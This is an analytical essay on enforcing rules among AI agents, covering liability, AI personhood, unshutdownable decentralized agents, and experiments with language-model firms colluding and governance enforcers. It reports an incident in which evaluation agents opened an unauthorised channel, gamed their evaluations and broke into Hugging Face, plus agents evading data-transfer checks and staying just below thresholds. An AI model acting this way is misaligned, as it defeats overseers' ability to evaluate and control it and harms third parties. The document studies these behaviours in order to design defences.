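Liability is harder to assign when agents hire one another. Suppose the manufacturer's selling agent gives a delivery agent from another company the deadline "3/4", meaning 4 March. The delivery agent passes the deadline to a third company's routing agent, which reads it as 3 April. The hospital runs out of gloves, although each agent acted reasonably by its own conventions.

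Current law handles this question poorly. In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that existing rules assume one developer, one deployer and one user. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not set out how three companies should share responsibility. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers, but a deployer may not know which other agents its own agent called on.

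Older legal doctrines run into similar trouble:

- The rules on component parts make the firm that assembles a product answer for what it chose to put in it. Here, an agent chose the components while it was running.
- An employer's liability for its employees depends on who authorised the action. No human authorised this combination of agents.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but the hospital would have to show how each contributed. Most multi-agent systems keep no adequate record of what one agent passed to another.

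Some of the evidence may disappear within minutes. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder whose AI agent offers to speed up the home internet. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents built by other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI investigates three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

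Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. A common identity standard would link each agent to that developer, and legislators would decide in advance how to divide liability. This choice matters most when one company can't pay. Suppose the hospital loses 900 tokens, the three companies are equally at fault, and one of them is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the hospital recovers 600. Under joint and several liability, it can collect all 900 from either solvent company. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the agent that started the chain is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise. This would give the hospital an obvious company to sue and the developer a reason to keep good logs.

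Some of the technical pieces exist, including logging conventions and shared protocols for communication between agents. But *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard covers the whole chain of delegation and that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Even a short chain of delegation can leave no one to sanction if the human at the top knows too little about the agents' actions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a company with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. Courts may find it hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents do next. If ignorance is a defence, founders will have a reason not to monitor their agents.

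### Duties for the agent itself

Another proposal is to build agents that refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and so could also commit the crimes people commit with computers. According to the summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), such agents should refuse to act illegally even when this would benefit their principals.

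In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power. Their argument draws on the law that governs human agents. An employee who commits fraud for an employer remains liable for it, which gives the employee a reason to refuse and makes it harder for the employer to profit from crime. An employer that replaces its staff with obedient software removes that obstacle. The danger is greatest in government, where officials who refuse unlawful orders are an important check on power.

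An agent needs no wallet or lasting identity if its obedience doesn't come from fear of a penalty. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses systems that accept law as a standard for their conduct instead of just trying to avoid sanctions. It also warns that laws written for people may not cover harms that arise only from machines' speed or numbers. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation.

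The proposal would make violations rarer, but it can't replace enforcement on an open platform. Nobody can yet guarantee that training will make an agent law-abiding, and a dishonest owner would choose an agent without this training. However, a duty on the agent could also be grounds for penalising people. If the law required every commercial agent to refuse fraud, a developer that sold one without adequate safeguards would be liable for that failure, even if it did not know about a particular fraud.

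### Should an AI have something to lose?

If an AI owns nothing, a court can't take anything from it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law will probably trap humans and powerful AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue over certain wrongs, so that both sides could make many small, profitable trades that they would lose by starting a conflict. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, they point out that companies and nation-states already have such rights.

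The threat of losing future trade can deter a trading partner from ordinary cheating, but not from a betrayal worth more than all the trade it would end. Rights of this kind would therefore do little to restrain an AI that could take everything at once.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form called the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp. Identified humans would own an A-corp, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate, so a court wouldn't have to work out which copy of an agent had acted.

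The A-corp is also meant to establish thick identity without anyone inspecting the agents' goals. A managing agent that shared control with an agent with different goals could lose the A-corp's money and computing power, so it would have reason to choose its subordinates carefully and check on them. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like agents with coherent goals, and so to take precautions to avoid paying damages.

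Sanctions deter an A-corp only if its AI managers weigh legal costs. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation to show that language models respond to such incentives, but other experiments have found mixed results. Owners might also give an A-corp only 50 tokens, leaving it unable to pay a court judgment from the start, so the law would need to require minimum capital or insurance. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require registration for access to large markets and computing power.

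Pope Leo XIV objects to AI personhood itself. On 30 October 2026, he told scientists and other experts that machines are tools and not persons (Leo XIV, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He warned that legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims "to confront a faceless entity" (English text reproduced in Marcus, *Report from the Vatican*, 2026). He also called for independent oversight and clear accountability mechanisms.

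His point that machines lack experience does not undermine Arbel and colleagues' case, because they defend legal personhood only as a way of shaping behaviour. His point about responsibility is stronger. Suppose that an AI causes 10,000 tokens of damage and owns 50. If its legal status shields the people who deployed it, the victim bears nearly the whole loss, and those people have less reason to be careful. The objection is weaker if the AI's assets are available in addition to human liability. An A-corp would have named owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For any other harm the AI causes, the victim could collect only what the A-corp holds.

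### Software that nobody owns

All these proposals need somebody to register the agent, train it or answer for it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that some systems will have nobody who can do so. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it. An agent built on that model can run on computers rented from strangers, inside sealed hardware that even the machine's operator can't inspect, and pay its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls.

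Hu and Rong distinguish an "accountability gap", where the enforcer can't find anyone responsible, from an "incapacitation gap", where it can find someone but that person can't stop the system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the software kept running because nobody could change or delete it.

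In Spore.fun, an experiment with AI agents, the agents pay for their own computing, and their creators can't inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down. An agent reproduces when the market value of its cryptocurrency token passes a threshold, and the experiment has produced five generations.

Hu and Rong conclude that rules addressed to someone fail here, whether they threaten punishment or require a licence in advance. Only constraints in the underlying software and hardware still work, because they don't depend on anyone's understanding or consent. They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum, neither of which requires anyone to identify a human principal. Under ERC-8004, agents join registries that record their identity and reputation, and an unregistered agent can't build a reputation or be found through the registry. Under ERC-8183, payment for a job stays locked until an evaluator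 confirms the work.

Their own evidence suggests this conclusion is too strong. They cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions through Tornado Cash, because other services that dealt with it complied. Pertsev's sentence couldn't stop the existing software, but it may also discourage other developers from launching something similar. An agent that needs to buy computing power or exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money still depends on businesses that a government can fine.

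Built-in constraints also have limits. The two standards govern only agents that use them, and an agent can move to a blockchain with weaker rules, just as Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. Hu and Rong also consider A-corps inadequate for this kind of software, because owners might take the blame for a system they couldn't stop.

Hu and Rong think the makers of sealed hardware and the people who maintain blockchains would be easier to regulate than the owners of anonymous agents, because they are fewer and easier to find. But these parties would then decide which agents could operate, often with less democratic oversight than the regulators they replaced. Hu and Rong therefore want the rules to be open to challenge and revision, which is hard to achieve with software that nobody can change.

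## Which parts of enforcement have to be central?

A platform that wants a common authority can choose which of the five functions of enforcement to give it. The authority could write the delivery rule and leave punishment to the buyers, or collect the fines and let outside judges decide who owes them. The case for centralising a function depends on what goes wrong when many agents share it.

### One rulebook, many punishers

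*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a market in which traders obey a law although nobody has the power to enforce it for them. In each round, the same seller deals with the same two buyers, who pay in advance. Sometimes the seller can cut costs in a way that leaves one buyer with worthless goods. The only penalty is a boycott, in which a buyer refuses to buy for one round.

Suppose the seller charges 10 tokens for an order that costs 6 to fill, so an honest sale earns it 4. Cheating one buyer saves the 6. If δ is 0.9, a boycott by the victim alone costs the seller 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 tokens, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 7.2 and cheating no longer pays. With a price P and a cost c, the model covers cases in which

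δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c),

so the buyers can deter the seller only by acting together.

To boycott a cheating seller together, buyers must agree on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast object that earlier models, including the one Weingast built with Milgrom and North, took this agreement for granted. A hospital that keeps no spare stock may have no use for gloves that arrive a day late, while a clinic with a full storeroom would hardly notice the delay. If the hospital boycotts by its own standard, the clinic can't tell whether the hospital was cheated, and the seller can't predict what will set off a boycott.

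The remedy in the model is a single public source of classifications, which Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic". It could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, and it needs no power over anyone. It announces whether a delivery was wrongful, and if so, both buyers boycott. If the buyers instead followed two rival sources and only one condemned a delivery, the seller would lose 3.6 tokens and go on cheating, even though both buyers were willing to punish it.

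The clinic has to give up a round of purchases over the hospital's loss, and it does so to keep the system alive. If it stayed out, the hospital and the seller would conclude that it no longer found the common logic worth supporting, boycotts would end and cheating would resume. Suppose the gloves are worth 20 tokens to the clinic, and an undeterred seller would cheat it in one round out of ten. Buying on those terms earns the clinic 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 tokens a round, which is what a boycott costs it. Let r be the share of the clinic's own grievances that the common logic would uphold. Deterring those violations is worth 0.1 × 20 × r = 2r tokens a round from the next round on, or 18r today. The clinic therefore joins the boycott if

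18r > 8, or r > 0.44.

Any doubt about whether the hospital will join raises that figure. The rulebook has to agree with each buyer's standards often enough, but it doesn't have to match them exactly. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this is why laws tend to be general, stable and open to argument, since buyers won't support a rulebook if they can't predict how they will fare under it.

The model assumes that everyone sees every delivery, that the seller stays in the market, that the common logic is neutral and that a boycott fails unless every buyer joins. Among 1,000 buyers, one that kept buying would hardly weaken a boycott, so free-riding could return. The rules only have to protect the buyers whose participation the boycott needs. Hadfield and Weingast concede that if a boycott by the elite were enough, the rules could ignore peasants. A platform's rules could ignore small traders for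 the same reason. The model also assumes there is no central punishment, so it can't show whether central punishment would work better.

Agents can also arrive at a shared classification without a single source. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), learning agents saw every punishment in their group and had a motive to punish whatever the group punished. Shared norms emerged without anyone issuing them. In *Normative Modules* (2024), a language-model agent learned to disregard an institution's rulings when enough of the agents around it did. But a group that learns its rules by watching punishments can't easily adopt a new delivery deadline next Monday unless somebody announces the change.

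The announced rules can still have many authors. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's distinction between operational rules for everyday dealings, collective-choice rules for how a group makes decisions, and constitutional rules for who has authority. On the glove platform, a buyer and seller could agree their own deadline, traders could vote to change the default terms, and a charter could set out who may vote. Traders need to know which rules are in force, but the platform company doesn't have to write them.

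### Violations that no trader will report

Real traders don't see every delivery, so detection usually starts with a complaint from somebody who has lost money. That fails for price-fixing, because all the sellers who know about it gain from it, and the buyers who pay for it may never find out.

Such a group can be large. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about the tests. Agents that share such an aim have little reason to report one another.

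Making all information public can make collusion easier. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that firms in a cartel have to watch one another, since any of them could profit by undercutting the agreed price. When the European Commission found container shipping companies signalling future price rises through public announcements, it made them stop publishing their intentions but didn't fine them. A public ledger that lets buyers check every sale would also let sellers check that their rivals were keeping prices up. A central monitor that sees all the prices and publishes few of them avoids this problem, if the traders can trust it.

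Authorities can also persuade members of a cartel to report it. In 2016 the Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI agents, in which the first to hand over its logs escapes punishment and later ones get smaller reductions.

Suppose that two sellers are fixing prices and each expects to gain another 500 tokens. The platform has a 30% chance of catching them and fining each 1,000. If both stay silent, each expects to come out 200 ahead. A seller that confesses first gives up the gain and escapes the fine, which leaves it with 0, while its silent partner pays 1,000. If p is the chance that the partner confesses, staying silent is worth

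200(1 − p) − 1,000p,

which falls below 0 once p exceeds one-sixth. The distrust that Hobbes thought ruinous is useful here, because even mild suspicion breaks up the cartel. The sellers then do the detecting themselves, but only because a central body can promise immunity and keep its promise. The method also needs agents that weigh such risks, which language models do unreliably.

### A central enforcer for two firms

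*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a central enforcer against collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose.

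The experiment was based on an earlier study in which language models divided such a market between them. With that study's demand figures, competing firms would each earn about 1,444 a round and buyers would pay about 63 for either product. If each firm made only the product that was cheaper for it to make and left the other to its rival, each could earn 1,800 and the price would rise to 70. The firms couldn't talk, but they saw the last 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for themselves.

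The enforcer worked from a "governance graph", a public file listing the states a firm could be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and every permitted move between them. A round went as follows:

1. A program called the Oracle checked the market data against fixed thresholds. It looked for firms that changed output in step or stopped varying it, for products that one firm dominated, and for firms that specialised.
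2. If the data crossed the thresholds, the Oracle opened a case.
3. Rules in the public file selected the move that the case called for.
4. A second program, the Controller, checked that the graph allowed this move, applied the penalty and added it to a permanent log.
5. Both firms read a notice that gave each firm's status and explained how to recover good standing.

Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and a firm could reduce them by behaving well for two rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same condition for deterrence, q × F > g, where q is the chance of a fine, F is its size and g is the gain from colluding. The gain is 1,800 − 1,444, or about 356. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion if it falls on more than 56% of the rounds in which a firm colludes. A 100% fine deters collusion if it falls on 20% of those rounds.

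The researchers compared the graph with two alternatives, no governance and a written notice in each firm's prompt prohibiting collusion. They ran each of the three arrangements 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. They graded every run from 0 to 4, according to how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded competitive levels.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
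|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Collusion fell under the graph in all six pairings. The prohibition did not reliably reduce it. The average collusion grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms.

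The Controller issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, along with 303 warnings and 12 suspensions. Unlike the agents in Teo's public goods game, these firms read in every round what they were doing wrong and what it would cost them, which may be why they responded.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, which were also two of the Oracle's four signals, and the notices advised firms to diversify. A firm could therefore improve its score by following the advice without competing any harder. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines also reduce profit, so the fall doesn't prove that buyers paid less. The effect of the fines is also uncertain, because the main comparison had no condition in which firms read the notices but paid no fines.

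Firms can adjust their behaviour to stay just within a public threshold. One condition for relief from penalties was a concentration index of at most 0.65. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so a firm could meet the condition with 77% of a product's sales, compared with about 64% under ordinary competition. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they propose hiding the triggers for intervention, as financial auditors do. This secrecy conflicts with Hadfield and Weingast's requirement that everyone be able to predict what counts as a violation. A platform could address both concerns by publishing the rule but keeping secret which trades it inspects and when.

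The written prohibition may have failed mostly because of its wording, rather than because written rules don't work. It told firms not to divide the market, but also to choose whatever quantities maximised their own profit. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment in which a clear rule was enough. A planning agent had a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. It could use one inside its own organisation, for a payoff that ranged from 10 down to 2, or send the file to an outsider for a payoff of 10, which was forbidden without approval. With no written rule, the agent sent the file out without approval in 46 of 384 trials. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to none. But the agent lost little by obeying, because asking for approval still gave a payoff of 9, and the forbidden act was a single recognisable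 step. Firms in the market gave up about a fifth of their profit by competing, and their violation was a pattern spread over many rounds.

The largest gap is that one operator supplies the data, runs both programs and keeps the log. The public file limits which penalties the Controller can apply, and a digital fingerprint reveals any change to the file. Anyone with the market data could rerun the rules and check the log. But an operator that wanted to protect a favoured firm could give the Oracle false quantities, and the Controller would then apply the declared rules to them correctly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test this. In the simulated town, a cheating host upheld every false report it was given. Letting the firms and their customers hold copies of the data would make such cheating easier to expose.

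### One judge or several?

Judges can't apply a rule consistently if they rely on different facts. X's experiment also compared two programs that blocked forbidden transfers. One checked the file's current label, and the other checked the owner's original restriction and any approval since. In 96 trials, the agent could relabel the file to get around the restriction. The first program let a forbidden transfer through in 22 of those trials, and the second in none. After the second program blocked an attempt, the agent usually finished the task properly. Many programs could do this checking, as long as they all consulted a record that the agent couldn't change. One or several parties could keep that record, and shared records still worked in the simulated town even when one organisation cheated.

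Several judges can make fewer mistakes than one. If each of three judges is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in only 2.8%. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Törnberg warns that agreement among agents that share a model is weak evidence. For scientific reviewing, Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and have them record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. The same precautions would suit a panel that decides whether a glove listing is misleading.

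But somebody has to settle cases where judges disagree. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a common logic needs one arbiter to resolve ambiguities, and they give this as a reason why complex legal systems usually have a single supreme court. This arbiter could hear very few cases and still keep the other judges consistent.

### Who applies the penalty?

Traders can boycott a seller without any central body, but many other penalties require control over something the violator needs. Idowu and colleagues list several for AI agents that only whoever runs the system can impose: taking away tools or communication channels, confining an agent to a probationary pool of partners, suspending it, and banning it permanently.

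That control usually covers only the platform itself. The World Bank, for example, barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from working on the Bank's projects for two years over collusion and fraud. A seller banned from one glove platform can move to another unless the second platform recognises the seller and honours the ban. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a central directory that ties each agent's identity to its legal owner. Platforms could then share a list of violators, and each could still decide whom to exclude.

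Emergencies make a stronger case for central control. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) notes that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans often won't be able to supervise them in real time. It proposes "circuit breakers" that automatically slow or halt trading when activity passes a danger threshold, as stock exchanges do in a crash. If each trader had to decide whether to stop, those that kept trading might profit while others paused, so few would stop. Whoever controls the circuit breakers can also use them against a competitor, which is a reason to make every halt expire unless a second body renews it.

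Penalties do not work on every agent, whoever imposes them. The companion paper to the market experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that well-calibrated sanctions make compliance each agent's best response whatever its internal preferences. This holds for firms told to maximise profit, but not for Anchor, the most frequent offender in the simulated town, which treated punishment as more of the conflict its owner had asked for.

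### Appeals and overlapping authorities

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues separate sanctions from the functions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. An enforcer can collect fines efficiently without any of these functions. They propose testing agent societies with different enforcers and different ways to repair mistakes, instead of measuring only how much agents cooperate.

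Appeals suffer most when the body that hears them also handles the rest of enforcement. If the courier's faulty scanner led a platform to fine a punctual seller, the platform would reach the same decision after checking the same scan again. A useful appeal needs a different judge and preferably different evidence, such as the hospital's own receipt. Törnberg proposes that authorities record their decisions and reasons so that an independent body can reassess them, and that evaluators keep their powers only while they perform well. He also warns that judging evaluators by their record may reward conformity and concentrate power in those who already have it.

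Ostrom used "polycentric" for arrangements in which several authorities make decisions independently and have overlapping areas of responsibility. In their early research on policing in American cities in the 1970s, she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments often served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones did, while crime laboratories and training could serve many departments at once. The best scale therefore depended on the task, and a market of AI agents might likewise combine local monitors and judges with a shared register of identities and a shared forensic service.

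*Distributional AGI Safety* comes close to this. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry that many limited agents could together reach general intelligence, the ability to perform any task that humans can. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several independent bodies could investigate the market and intervene, while licensed auditors and insurers would compete to check compliance. The plan is untested, and it still needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure". They warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture that infrastructure.

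How overlapping authorities share their powers matters as much as how many there are. Suppose that three overseers each catch 70% of violations and each wrongly accuse 2% of honest sellers, and that their errors are independent:

| Who can act against a seller | Violators caught | Honest sellers accused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| Any two together | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Only all three together | 34.3% | Almost none |

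It would be sensible to let any overseer open an investigation but require two to agree on a serious penalty. Competition among overseers also needs care, because a seller that alone chooses its auditor will tend to choose a lenient one. A judge that both buyer and seller must accept has a reason to be fair. Idowu and colleagues add that regulators who work with an industry for long enough can adopt its outlook without noticing, which is why some agencies rotate their staff.

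### What was in place by late 2026

Some central functions already existed by late 2026, each within one platform or jurisdiction. OKX managed identities and escrow for its own marketplace, the EU's AI Act set legal duties, and under California's AB 316 victims had to bring their own cases in the ordinary courts.

Shared systems to connect such arrangements were still to be built. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* called for standard agent IDs, model registries, continuous monitoring, automatic containment and channels for reporting incidents. These recommendations came from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, not from a survey of what companies run privately.

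### Central or distributed, function by function

| Function | Conditions that favour a central body | Conditions that favour distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | Traders must punish together but disagree about what counts as cheating, or rules have to change quickly | Traders' needs differ, and a contract affects only the parties that sign it |
| Detecting a violation | Everyone who sees the violation gains from it, the pattern spans many trades, or public data would help sellers collude | Victims know that they have been cheated and can report it cheaply and safely |
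| Judging it | Conflicting verdicts would leave a seller both liable and cleared | The platform's owner has its own agents in the market, and independent judges can check the same record |
| Applying the consequence | Traders rarely meet twice, the penalty requires control of a deposit or account, or trading has to stop within seconds | Traders know one another's records and gain by avoiding cheats |
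| Hearing appeals | Lower judges disagree, and somebody has to end the dispute | The first judge may be biased or may have relied on faulty evidence |
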